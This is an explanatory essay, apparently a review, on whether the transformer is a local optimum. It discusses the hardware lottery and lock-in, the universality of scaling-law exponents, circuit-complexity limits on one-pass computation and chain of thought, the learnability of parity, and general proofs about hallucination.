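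Children also learn from much more than words. If the eyes deliver one megabyte of data a second, a child who is awake for 11 hours a day takes in about 58 terabytes by the age of four. Chinchilla's training text comes to about six. By that measure the child has more data, although most of it is repetitive. Sutskever points out that a five-year-old spends most of the time at home and sees little variety. Children born blind also learn to talk. If sight and action turn out to matter, developers can train transformers on video and let them act in simulated worlds. That would change the training but not the architecture, so the gap between children and language models is weak evidence about the architecture.

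Finally, a design that is efficient in the brain may not be efficient on a computer. *Should attention be all we need?* (Fishman and Hancox-Li, 2022) describes several differences between biological and artificial neurons. An artificial neuron multiplies each input x by a weight w, adds up the results and applies a nonlinear function f, giving f(Σwx). In a biological neuron, the branches that receive the inputs first apply a function g to them, giving f(Σw·g(x)). Biological neurons also communicate in spikes and respond only when their inputs change, which saves energy. Since the 1990s, researchers have proposed artificial networks that work this way, but standard chips are badly suited to them.

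Sutskever raises the related possibility that neurons "do more compute than we think". The brain might then need less data because it does more computation, and a design that copied it could require too much computation to train on today's chips. Resemblance to the brain has not reliably predicted performance, either. Convolutional networks, which process images through small overlapping windows, were partly inspired by studies of the visual cortex. The transformer had no biological inspiration, but Fishman and Hancox-Li note that by 2022 transformers regularly outperformed convolutional networks on image tasks.

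### The hardware lottery

Supporters of this view argue that the leading companies aren't using a better design because the field has become locked in to the transformer. Hooker (2020) coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better. Neural networks lost this lottery for decades. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2022) recounts that researchers introduced many of the key ideas of deep learning in the 1950s and 1980s, but couldn't use them at scale until the 2010s. By then they had far more data and, crucially, graphics processors, which chipmakers had developed for video games.

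Buteau, in *Lessons from Llion Jones*, quotes Jones as saying that the transformer's inventors designed it to run as fast as possible on the chips of the time, and that now "the hardware is designed for the transformer". During training, a transformer can process all the tokens of a text at once, which suits chips that do thousands of multiplications in parallel, whereas a traditional recurrent network has to finish one token before it starts the next. As chipmakers speed up the operations that transformers use most, an unusual design falls further behind, even if nothing is wrong with it.

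Whether the transformer won unfairly depends on what "best" means. If it means the best performance for a given budget, running fast on real chips is one of a design's merits. The hardware lottery matters more if chipmakers could have built equally cheap hardware for a design that learns better. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that text diffusion models, which draft a whole passage and refine it in several steps instead of writing one token at a time, may have lost this lottery. They are an awkward example because many of them use a transformer and differ mainly in how they are trained and generate text.

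Lock-in also affects people and software. Fishman and Hancox-Li argue that a researcher who leaves neural networks for another method gives up mature programming tools, years of shared intuition about what works, and an audience excited about the results. Each year of work on the dominant method also makes the next year's work easier, so its lead keeps growing. Much the same applies to a researcher who leaves the transformer. Changes that fit inside the transformer, such as mixtures of experts and linear attention, have spread anyway, so lock-in probably hurts designs that would need new training software or chips the most.

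People who hold this view have some evidence that a favoured method can look better than it is. Part of the transformer's success with images came from engineering improvements that other networks could also use. When researchers added some of these to an older convolutional network, it became competitive with transformers on large image datasets. It did not pull far ahead of them, which is what Jones hopes a successor will do. In metric learning, which trains networks to place similar items close together, a decade of new methods brought very little progress once researchers allowed for the extra compute.

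### Measuring the concentration of research

Klinger and colleagues looked for signs of lock-in by sorting AI preprints into topics and measuring their diversity. They found that diversity had stagnated in recent years, and that research involving companies was less diverse and more influential than academic research.

In a much larger study four years later, *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) analysed 7.2 million English-language computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. They took the ten most distinctive keywords from each abstract and used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly each year's papers were spread across them. The coefficient is 0 when every keyword is equally common and approaches 1 when a few dominate. It stayed at about 0.26 through the rise of the Web, the smartphone and the first years of deep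 learning. It began to climb in 2017, the year of the transformer, and reached 0.33 within eight years. Citations also became more concentrated, with their coefficient rising from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69.

Lu and colleagues also tracked researchers who changed fields. They assigned each author to AI, systems or theory each year, based on where the author published most that year, and counted 918,862 moves between fields. About 54% of the moves were into AI, so at most 46% were out of it, and AI had a net gain of researchers from the other two fields. Over the same eight years, AI's share of computer science papers rose from 40% to over 55%.

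To see whether ideas were running out, Lu and colleagues treated each noun in regular use as an idea and counted it as dead after three years without regular use. The number of living ideas grew after each breakthrough, levelled off and then dropped below the fitted curve. The drop was modest after AlexNet, the 2012 image recognition network that started the deep learning boom, and severe after the transformer. The number has begun to bend downward again since large language models took off in 2022, but Lu and colleagues say it is too early to draw a definite conclusion. They argue that a dominant method uses up the variety of ideas from which its successor would have come.

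The keyword data show a narrowing in computer science as a whole, but the case for the transformer being a local optimum needs a narrowing in the range of architectures. Keywords can't show that, because a paper that moves a normalization layer and a paper that tries to replace attention altogether may have nearly the same ones. Within AI, the same data show more new ideas and fewer dying ones than in the rest of computer science. The field has also grown so much that more researchers may be working on alternatives to the transformer today than in 2017, even if they are a smaller share of it. So much else changed after 2017, including the amount of money in AI, that the timing alone can't establish that the transformer caused the narrowing.

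One finding does support Jones's complaint about strange ideas. In 73,089 peer reviews from 2017 to 2025, reviewers' confidence in their judgement fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale. Lu and colleagues suggest that conferences now struggle to match papers with experts. An unsure reviewer may be more likely to reject an unfamiliar architecture than a small improvement to a familiar one, although the study didn't test this.

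### Untested alternatives

Even if lock-in is severe, it shows only that researchers have not tested the alternatives properly. Suppose each serious attempt at a new design has a 1% chance of producing a successor to the transformer. Ten attempts would have a 90% chance of all failing, so ten failures would be almost no evidence about whether a successor is possible. If 500 attempts failed, which would happen less than 1% of the time, that would be strong evidence that the true chance per attempt is lower than assumed. Lock-in keeps the number of serious attempts low, which makes the lack of a successor so far less informative. It has no bearing on the chance that any one attempt succeeds, which could be zero. Fishman and Hancox-Li write that the only way to find out whether other approaches would work better is to put similar amounts of time and energy into them.

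The early work on a successor need not take much compute. Sutskever notes that AlexNet needed only two graphics processors, and that no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64 of the chips available in 2017, which he thinks would be about two of today's. Patel objected that the transformer became the standard only after people had validated it with more and more compute, and Sutskever agreed. A small laboratory could therefore discover a successor, but it would probably need much larger training runs to convince anyone else, and at that scale the successor would be competing with years of tuning, software and chip design for the transformer.

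## The view that architecture changes only the constants

A third view is that the choice between the transformer and its rivals matters less than either side thinks. On this view, many designs share the same exponent in the scaling law and a better one only has a smaller coefficient, so a developer with a large enough budget could match it with a transformer. Supporters disagree about what determines the exponent. The older explanation is the structure of the data, and a newer one is a few general features of how networks store information and learn.

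### Exponents set by the data

The idea began as an observation by Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017). In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, they trained networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on larger and larger subsets of their data. Error fell as a power of the amount of data, with exponents between 0.07 and 0.35 depending on the domain, whereas most earlier theory had predicted 0.5 or 1. Better architectures and optimizers lowered the error but did not change the exponent within each domain.

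Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, tested this view on three translation systems with about 300 million parameters each. One was a standard transformer, one produced its output with a recurrent network, and one was a transformer of the kind used in GPT. As the training data grew to 512 million sentence pairs, a single exponent p of about 1/4 fitted all three. With equal exponents, a design with coefficient α₁ needs (α₁/α₂)^(1/p) times as much data as one with coefficient α₂ at any target loss. A coefficient that is 10% worse therefore requires 1.1⁴, or about 1.5, times as much data. Replacing human translations with machine-made ones, however, did worsen the exponent. Bansal and colleagues warned that the result might not hold for very different architectures, and all three of theirs were at least partly transformers.

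The usual explanation is that networks learn common things first. Suppose predicting text takes many separate facts and skills, and the frequency of the k-th most common is proportional to k^(−(1+α)). After D examples, a network has met roughly the first D^(1/(1+α)) of them. The total frequency of the rest, and so the reducible loss, is proportional to D^(−α/(1+α)). If α is 0.4, the reducible loss is proportional to about D^(−0.29). Hutter derived this formula in *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) from a model he called "totally unrealistic" as a picture of deep learning, and he did not know whether it would hold more widely. In 2023 Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed a similar theory of language models, in which what a network learns comes in separate units.

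Hutter's formula has no term for the network, so any design that learned in this way would have the same exponent. But Liu and Gore point out that in many other data-based theories, the exponent also depends on features of the architecture, such as the number of layers.

### Exponents set by general mechanisms

Liu and Gore theorized in June 2026 that the exponents would stay the same for a wide range of data. They borrow the term "universality class" from physics, where very different materials can follow the same power laws. Their theory combines three earlier papers, each about one source of loss: too little training, width or depth.

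The first source involves the softmax function, the last step in a language model, which turns a score yᵢ for each possible token into a probability e^(yᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(yⱼ). The next token is often nearly certain, and the model can express near-certainty only by making the scores very different from one another. Let β be the spread of the scores. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, analysed a one-layer network whose scores were still much less spread out than they needed to be. They found that the remaining loss is proportional to 1/β. The slope of the loss, which drives learning, is proportional to 1/β², so β grows more and more slowly:

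dβ/dτ ∝ 1/β²

Here τ is training time, counted in steps weighted by the learning rate. In the solution, β grows as τ^(1/3), so the loss falls as τ^(−1/3), and halving this part of the loss takes eight times as much training. When the correct probabilities were nearly equal, the loss fell much faster, almost exponentially.

Liu and colleagues found exponents very close to 1/3 in Pythia, a family of open transformers with copies saved throughout training. The derivation only partly explains this, because the spread of the scores stopped growing partway through training, yet the loss kept falling at the same rate. Liu and colleagues attribute the later gains to weight vectors changing direction, which their equations don't cover.

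The second source is width. A model a few thousand numbers wide has to represent tens of thousands of tokens and many more concepts. A space with m dimensions has room for only m perpendicular directions, so the model gives its features overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition. Each active feature adds a little noise to the others. If many directions are spread evenly, their average squared overlap is about 1/m, and the loss falls in proportion to 1/m.

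Liu, Liu and Gore got this result in a toy model for many patterns of feature frequency (*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, 2025). The exponent rose above 1 only when frequencies fell off faster than about k^(−1.5), and token frequencies in real text fall off more slowly, roughly as 1/k. When they suppressed superposition, the toy model did not represent rare features and its exponent depended on the data again, as in the older theories. They also measured a width exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 across four families of open language models. According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), these measurements support a particular reading of the model's output layer but don't identify what causes the loss in the rest of the network.

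The third source is depth. In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) tracked how each layer changes the vectors that pass through it. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the vectors for 99.6% of tokens kept changing by similar small amounts through all the middle layers. The vectors for easy tokens should have stopped changing early if every layer built on the one before to reach a higher level of abstraction. In deeper models, each layer changed the vectors less. The researchers concluded that most layers make noisy attempts at the same correction. Averaging ℓ independent attempts divides the error by √ℓ, and the loss depends on the square of the error, so the loss falls as 1/ℓ. A fit to the Chinchilla experiments of Hoffmann and colleagues gave an exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3, which is close to 1 and far from the 3 expected if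 the layers were small steps along a smooth path. The researchers can't exclude some other mechanism with the same exponent.

### From three terms to a sixth root

Adding the three sources to the irreducible loss L₀ gives Liu and Gore's formula:

L = c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + L₀

Architecture and data can change the coefficients c_τ, c_m and c_ℓ, but not the exponents. To relate loss to compute, Liu and Gore first find the best network shape. A transformer of width m and depth ℓ has about N = 12m²ℓ parameters, and for a given N the loss is lowest when m/ℓ = c_m/(2c_ℓ). Width and depth should therefore grow in proportion, each as N^(1/3), and their two loss terms combine into c_N/N^(1/3). If the model sees each piece of text only once, training time is roughly proportional to the number of tokens D, so the training-time term becomes c_D/D^(1/3).

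Training takes about C = 6ND operations. For a given C, the loss is lowest when N and D also grow in proportion, each as C^(1/2). The result is

L = c_C/C^(1/6) + L₀

Halving the reducible loss therefore takes 64 (2⁶) times as much compute. In a model with the best shape and the best amount of data, half of the reducible loss comes from limited training, a third from limited width and a sixth from limited depth.

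### How well the formula fits

Liu and Gore fitted the formula to Pythia, the Chinchilla experiments and Farseer, a third family of transformers. With the exponents fixed at their predicted values, the curves matched the data closely after Liu and Gore excluded the least-trained models. A harder test is to fit the exponents to the data as well.

| Exponent for | Predicted | Fitted | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
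| Training time | 0.33 | 0.31 to 0.37 | Pythia |
| Data | 0.33 | 0.34 ± 0.01 | Chinchilla |
| Data | 0.33 | 0.35 ± 0.01 | Farseer |
| Parameters | 0.33 | 0.30 ± 0.01 | Farseer |
| Width | 1 | 0.87 ± 0.06 | Chinchilla |
| Depth | 1 | 0.97 ± 0.20 | Chinchilla |

These are close to the prediction, but the ones for parameters and width fall short of it by more than twice the stated error. The practical difference is modest. With the exponents fitted to Farseer, halving the reducible loss would take about 73 times the compute instead of 64.

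The evidence for training time and data is much better than the evidence for width and depth. Liu and Gore caution that Pythia covers too narrow a range of sizes to test the width and depth terms well, and they had only six models to estimate both coefficients and the floor from. Farseer's data can't separate the effects of width and depth because its designers always increased the two together. The remaining evidence comes from the Chinchilla experiments, where the analysis of the best use of compute stops at about 6 × 10²¹ operations, roughly a hundredth of what DeepMind used to train Chinchilla.

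Other theorists get different exponents. Yang (2025), in *Unifying Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Transformers Scaling Law*, derives an exponent of 1/7 for transformers, which would mean that halving the reducible loss takes 128 times the resources. The derivation assumes that training barely changes the weights and that the model predicts numbers, not tokens. Another theory, based on the statistics of language, predicts a data exponent of 0.14 to 0.19, which matches the early part of training. Liu and Gore suggest that this theory and the softmax explanation could both be right, with the data setting the exponent early on, while the model's probabilities are still fairly flat, and the softmax setting it later.

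### Other architectures, same data

Since all three families are transformers, the fits can't show that other designs share their exponents. The theory gives a reason to expect that they do, because none of the three derivations relies on attention and the toy models leave it out. Recurrent and hybrid language models usually have a softmax output, a limited width and a stack of similar layers too, so they should belong to the same class. If so, replacing attention, as most of the transformer's rivals do, won't improve the exponent.

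Some direct evidence suggests that different designs learn much the same thing from the same data. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, a recurrent design without attention. For more than 6,000 saved copies of models, it plotted loss on ordinary text against loss on the correct answers to test questions. Llama and Mamba models trained on the same data fell on nearly the same curve, while changing the data moved the curve a long way.

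In one comparison, researchers trained a Llama model and a Mamba model, each with about 420 million parameters, on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Both reached a loss of 2.90 on that kind of text, and their average losses on the test questions were 4.04 for Llama and 3.88 for Mamba. When both designs were trained on The Pile, a more varied collection, the test losses were 4.68 for Llama and 4.70 for Mamba. Switching architecture changed the test loss by at most 0.16, while switching data changed it by at least 0.64.

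This counts against Jones's hope that a different design would learn something more natural from the same text, at least for this rival design and these tests. It is weaker support for equal exponents, because the curves leave out compute. Two designs could follow the same curve even if loss fell much faster with added compute for one than for the other. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also mention an exception, found by other researchers, in which adding layers during training changed the relationship between loss and test accuracy.

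### What a rival could save

If the view is correct, a transformer can reach the same loss as any rival in its class by using a fixed multiple of the rival's compute. No rival in the class could then pass Kaiser's test of starting slower and improving faster.

Constant-factor savings can still be large. In Liu and Gore's formula, the compute needed to reach a given loss is proportional to c_D³ · c_m² · c_ℓ. Halving the depth coefficient c_ℓ would halve the compute, halving the width coefficient c_m would cut it to a quarter, and halving the data coefficient c_D would cut it to an eighth. Liu and Gore expect mixtures of experts and looped transformers to change mainly the depth coefficient, which by this formula is the least valuable to reduce. Such designs also change how much computation each parameter does, so the real saving could be larger or smaller. Liu and Gore think most near-term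 progress will come from better coefficients, and that developers may be able to improve c_D without changing the transformer's design, just by tuning the learning rate and batch size.

The claim that a transformer can always catch up also requires the two designs to have the same floor. Liu and Gore, like Hoffmann and colleagues, assume this without showing it when they take the floor to be the entropy of the data alone. The fits also can't locate the floor precisely. Hoffmann and colleagues put it at 1.69, while Liu and Gore's two versions of the formula give 1.76 and 1.79 for nearly the same set of experiments. The spread of 0.1 is large compared with the 0.25 of reducible loss that Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives for Chinchilla.

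### Moving to a better class

Liu and Gore expect other universality classes to exist, and they don't claim that 1/6 is the best possible exponent. Researchers would have to break at least one of the three mechanisms to reach another class.

Improving the training-time term offers the largest gain. If its exponent rose from 1/3 to 1 and nothing else changed, the compute exponent would rise from 1/6 to 1/4, and halving the reducible loss would take 16 times the compute instead of 64. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a training-time exponent of about 1 in a toy network with superposition. Liu and Gore cite this result as preliminary evidence of another class. But the toy network had no softmax and was trained to minimise squared error, so it avoided the problem that slows language models down.

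For real language models, Liu and colleagues suggest two ways to speed up training in their paper on training time. One is an architecture that uses some hierarchy among tokens, so that it never has to give probabilities for the whole vocabulary at once. The other is an optimizer that makes faster progress than following the slope of the loss. A better optimizer would change the training recipe, and transformers would benefit as much as their rivals. Liu and Gore note that the new optimizer Muon seems so far to have sped up training by only a constant factor.

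Improving the use of depth would help less. If layers worked as steps along a smooth path, with loss falling as 1/ℓ³, halving the reducible loss would still take about 40 times the compute. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues would like architectures whose layers build on one another, and mention running the same layers repeatedly, or looping, as a promising direction. Liu and Gore, however, expect looped transformers to keep the old exponents unless looping changes the underlying mechanism. *Coupled Scaling* (Wang, 2026) cites an experiment in which a looped model improved faster with compute than an ordinary one, but the two also differed in width, number of experts and attention settings.

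## What a transformer of fixed design can and cannot compute

Theorists have mostly looked for limits on what transformers can compute by comparing them with circuits, whose own limits computer scientists have studied for decades.

### Circuits and the class TC⁰

A circuit is a network of gates, each of which takes in bits (0s and 1s) and outputs one bit. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate reverses its one input. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half its inputs are 1. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from an input to the output. Gates at the same level can work at once, so depth measures how long the answer takes when hardware is plentiful.

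Each circuit takes inputs of one length, so theorists study families with one circuit for every length n. A problem is in TC⁰ if such a family can solve it with constant depth and polynomial size, meaning that the size grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

One problem in TC⁰ is parity, which asks whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. With some constant bits added to its inputs, a majority gate can test whether at least k of the n bits are 1. One layer of gates runs this test for every k. The next layers combine the tests for k and k + 1 to check, for each odd k, whether exactly k bits are 1, and an OR gate combines the results. The circuit needs about 2n gates, but its depth is the same for every n. With only AND, OR and NOT gates, no circuit family of constant depth and polynomial size can compute parity. The problems that such families can solve form the class AC⁰,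 which is therefore smaller than TC⁰.

TC⁰ lies inside P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomially many steps. Theorists generally believe P is much larger, but nobody has proved that the two classes differ (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*).

### Why one pass stays inside TC⁰

When a transformer answers in one pass, an input of any length goes through the same number of layers. A feed-forward layer does a fixed amount of arithmetic on each vector. An attention layer averages up to n vectors for each token, where n is the number of tokens in the input. Majority gates can add n numbers in constant depth, for much the same reason that they can count, so a circuit of constant depth can replace each layer. The depth of a stack of 80 such circuits still doesn't grow with n, so everything the transformer can do in one pass is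 in TC⁰.

The proof assumes that the transformer calculates with numbers of about log n bits, where n is the length of the input. If the number of bits stays constant as inputs get longer, the transformer can't count well enough for very long inputs and can compute only functions in AC⁰. Twenty bits are enough to count to about a million, so the assumption is reasonable for inputs of practical length.

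Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) show in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that a transformer of fixed depth stays in TC⁰ even if its width grows polynomially with the input length. Extra width gives the network more room for intermediate results but no extra rounds of attention. Widening alone could take the network beyond TC⁰ only if the width grew faster than any polynomial in the input length.

They also tested the effects of depth and width by training transformers to track the order of five objects through a series of shuffles, a task that theorists believe is outside TC⁰. At a width of 512, every 4.8 extra layers doubled the number of shuffles that the best models could follow with at least 95% accuracy. At a depth of six layers, doubling the width added only about seven shuffles. According to these fits, a 24-layer model of width 512 can follow about 310 shuffles, and a six-layer model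 would need a width of hundreds of trillions to match it. That width is an extreme extrapolation, since the widths they tested went up to only 1,024, but it suggests how poorly width substitutes for depth on this kind of task.

### Are two points connected?

Graph connectivity is a standard example of a problem that probably lies outside TC⁰. The input is n points with lines between some of them, and the question is whether any route leads from point s to point t. Finding a route resembles following a long chain of inferences, in which each fact leads to the next.

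Following the route one line at a time could take n − 1 steps, but there is a faster method. Let Bₗ(i, j) mean that a route of at most 2ˡ lines leads from i to j. The input gives B₀ directly. In each round, the method looks for a midpoint:

Bₗ₊₁(i, j) is true if, for some point k, Bₗ(i, k) and Bₗ(k, j) are both true

Each round doubles the length of the routes covered, so the method needs log₂ n rounds, rounded up, for n points. For 1,000 points, ten rounds are enough, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

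Merrill and Sabharwal built a transformer that runs this method. It uses n² tokens for the pairs (i, j) and n³ blank tokens for the triples (i, k, j). Two layers carry out each round, and another 18 prepare the data and read out the answer. A model with 32 layers can therefore handle any graph of up to 128 points, and one with 80 layers can handle about 2.1 billion points. The construction guarantees these sizes, but a more efficient one might handle larger graphs with the same number of layers.

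The second number cannot be reached in practice, because a graph of 2.1 billion points would need about 10²⁸ blank tokens, far more than any computer could process. Even a graph of 128 points needs about two million. Memory would limit an 80-layer model using this method long before depth did.

Depth growing as log n has been proven to be enough for connectivity, but the claim that constant depth is not enough depends on the conjecture that connectivity is outside TC⁰. Any problem that a computer can solve with about log n bits of working memory reduces to connectivity by a simple translation. If TC⁰ contained connectivity, it would contain all of those problems too, which theorists consider very unlikely but cannot rule out.

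### What lifts the limit

A transformer can do more computation on a problem without new weights. It can write a chain of thought or loop its layers, or its developers can add padding, blank tokens where it can store intermediate results. Theorists have worked out what each method adds.

| How the transformer runs | What it can compute |
|---|---|
| One pass, fixed depth | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| One pass with polynomially many padding tokens | Exactly TC⁰ |
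| Padding, with layers looped about (log n)ᵈ times | Exactly TCᵈ, for circuits of depth about (log n)ᵈ |
| Chain of thought of about log n steps | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Chain of thought of polynomially many steps | Exactly P |
| Chain of thought of unlimited length | Anything a Turing machine can |

Every row is a theorem, although some of the proofs use a simplified form of attention. No one has proved that the classes differ. If TC⁰ equals P, one pass with enough padding can compute everything that a polynomially long chain of thought can.

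A short chain of thought adds no computational power because a circuit can test every possible chain in parallel. With two symbols, there are only n texts of length log₂ n. The circuit can include a copy of the transformer for each text and select the text in which every symbol matches what the transformer would have written. With a larger vocabulary, the number of texts is a higher power of n, which is still polynomial.

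The trick fails with longer chains because the number of possible texts grows too fast. Kolaitis and Sengupta outline how a transformer can then imitate a Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time. At each step, the transformer writes a token that records the machine's state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To find out what is on the current square, the transformer uses attention to add up all the moves so far, which gives the machine's position, and then to look up what the machine wrote the last time it was there. They cite a 2026 proof that even ordinary softmax attention can simulate any Turing machine in this way.

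Padding gives the transformer more working space but no more sequential steps. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) that padded transformers can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰. Looping adds sequential steps, so as d increases, a padded and looped transformer can solve more of NC, the class of problems that parallel computers can solve very quickly. NC includes graph connectivity and checking whether a program follows its language's grammar. It probably doesn't include evaluating an arbitrary circuit, which seems to require going through the gates level by level.

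Results like these used to depend heavily on how theorists idealised the transformer. In *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) examined which of these choices affect what a transformer can compute when it has enough padding. Depth matters, and so does whether the number of bits per number grows with the input length n. Growing it faster than log n adds nothing, and neither does extra width, as long as each token has room for about log n bits in total. It also makes no difference whether attention is soft or picks out only the best matches. These findings make it more likely that the theorems describe real models, although real models rarely use padding. Svete and colleagues conjecture that a transformer without padding can't reach all of TC⁰, because attention compares only about n² pairs of tokens and some problems need more parallel work than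 that.

### A limit on one pass

If the conjectures hold, there is a limit to what a transformer can compute in one pass through a fixed number of layers. This limit doesn't apply to a system that writes out its steps and reads them back. Developers can also raise the limit without changing the architecture, because depth is part of a model's size. Each added layer multiplies the size of the problem that the model can handle, but developers don't always add layers when they build a new model. GLM-5, for example, has fewer than its predecessor.

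A chain of thought can get a transformer past the ceiling, but it takes time because the model must write each token before starting the next. For a graph of 100,000 points, a search that writes one token per point would take about 17 minutes at 100 tokens a second. The doubling method would need only 17 rounds, but it would also need 10¹⁵ padding tokens and therefore an enormous amount of hardware.

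Running many short chains of thought in parallel cannot always replace running one long chain. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) studied graphs made of two separate pieces, where the model must identify which of two points is in the same piece as a third. Assuming that TC⁰ doesn't contain every problem solvable in logarithmic memory, they proved that one polynomially long chain can always find the answer, while a majority vote among polynomially many chains of constant length does hardly better than chance. They also analysed a simplified reasoner that looks up the neighbours of one point at each step. When each piece is a single path of L lines, L − 1 lookups are always enough, but with fewer than about half as many, the reasoner does no better than chance. When they trained small transformers on connectivity with reinforcement learning, the models gradually learned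 to write longer chains.

A different architecture would face much of the same trade-off. NC is defined by parallel computers in general, so any design that answers in a few parallel steps has to stay inside it. To compute anything outside NC, a design has to take many steps in sequence, and avoiding such steps is the transformer's great advantage in training. But there is still room to improve on the transformer between TC⁰ and NC. The code-evaluating hybrids that Merrill and colleagues studied use some of that room and still train efficiently on parallel chips.

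### What training can find

Parity is the best-known case where suitable weights exist but training fails to find them. In 2022 David Chiang and Peter Cholak showed how to set a transformer's weights by hand so that it computes parity, but they couldn't get a transformer to learn it. Recurrent networks learn parity easily and compute it correctly on strings longer than their training examples.

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explained the failure using average sensitivity. This is the number of input bits that would change the answer if flipped alone, averaged over all inputs. For parity on n bits it is n, because flipping any bit changes the answer. For majority it grows only as √n, and for reporting the first bit it is 1.

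Parity is hard for transformers because attention averages over tokens. When it averages over n tokens, changing one typically moves the result by about 1/n, and for parity that small change has to reverse the answer. Normalization layers, which rescale each vector to a standard size, can magnify the change, but they also magnify any small error in the weights. Hahn and Rofin proved that, in a wide enough transformer that computes parity on long inputs, even a tiny random change to the weights ruins the output. With answers of +1 and −1, the average squared change in the output is about 1 or more, as much as if the model had answered 0 every time. The weight settings that compute parity are therefore isolated points around which the error rises steeply, and training is unlikely to find them.

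Writing down intermediate steps also removes this obstacle. If the model records the running parity after each bit, each new entry depends only on the previous entry and the next bit. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) adds that multiplication and finding the median are just as sensitive as parity, so the difficulty extends beyond one artificial problem.

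*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) proves that the weights that compute parity at every length take up zero volume in the space of all possible weights, so random starting weights will almost surely miss them. The paper calls such functions "provably unlearnable", which is too strong for practical purposes. The same theorem covers reporting the first bit, which transformers learn well at the lengths researchers have tried. Real normalization layers also add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, and the paper proves that with this constant, no transformer can keep a clear margin between yes and no at every length for any function whose answer varies. The theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, and don't establish the length at which these problems begin.

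In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) compared the predictions of seven theories with what transformers learned on 19 tasks. They trained a four-layer transformer on inputs of up to 256 items. In separate runs, they varied the model size and the way of encoding position, training on up to 32 items and testing on up to 256. They also gave 17 of the tasks to five pretrained language models, which had to answer without a chain of thought.

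Seventeen of the 19 tasks are in TC⁰, but the four-layer model learned only eight of them, and the pretrained models could do only two of the 15 they tried. All the models failed at the other two tasks, both forms of graph connectivity, as the theory predicts. Being outside TC⁰ is thus a fairly good sign that a transformer will fail, but being inside it is a poor guide to whether one will succeed. Even when a prediction of failure is correct, the explanation may be wrong. On parity, the models couldn't fit their own training examples, which suggests that training got stuck, regardless of what the network could express.

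The most accurate of the seven theories treats attention as plain counting, and it was right about 16 of the 19 tasks for the four-layer model. It can't represent looking something up by its content, so it wrongly predicted that transformers would fail to find an earlier copy of a token and report what came after it. They learned this easily. Small transformers also learned majority and could do it on inputs eight times as long as those they were trained on, but none of the pretrained models could do it for 128 items without a chain of thought. The architecture can evidently express and learn majority, so the pretrained models' failure must have another cause, such as their training data.

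### Proofs that apply to every model

Several recent papers claim to prove fundamental limits of language models, usually that they must sometimes hallucinate (state falsehoods as if they were facts). Such a limit could count against the transformer only if some other design avoided it. A simple check is to replace "language model" with "computer program" in the proof and see whether it still works.

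Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, begin with a diagonal argument. They list all the models in some family as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and all possible inputs as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. They then define the "truth" f so that, for every i, f(sᵢ) differs from hᵢ's answer on sᵢ. Every model in the family is therefore wrong about at least one input. The proof doesn't rely on attention or layers, and they note that it holds equally for recurrent networks. Some program outside the family does compute f, but any family that a computer can list and that includes this program will fail on another function made in the same way. Because f is invented to contradict each model once, the proof identifies no real question that a model must get wrong.

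They extend this to infinitely many errors per model, but their proof contains a mistake. The model to contradict on input k is chosen by the formula k mod (k + 1), which always equals k, so the proof again guarantees only one error per model. Listing every model infinitely often would repair it.

The argument from the halting problem concerns whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this correctly in all cases. If a model that always answers yes or no were wrong about only finitely many programs, someone could add a table with the right answers for those, and the two together would do what Turing proved impossible. The model must therefore be wrong about infinitely many programs, and so must any other program that always answers, including any successor to the transformer. A model that may say "I don't know" can avoid these errors by leaving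 some questions unanswered.

Other proofs concern information. A model can't work out arbitrary facts, such as people's birthdays, from a general rule, so it has to see each one in training. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved in 2024 that a well-calibrated model must hallucinate at a rate at least as high as the share of facts that appear only once in its training data. This limit comes from learning from data, so a different network would have it too. Majumdar's limit on reliability, I(X; Y)/H(Y), also doesn't depend on the model. H(Y) is the uncertainty about the right output Y, and I(X; Y) is the part of that uncertainty that the input X resolves.

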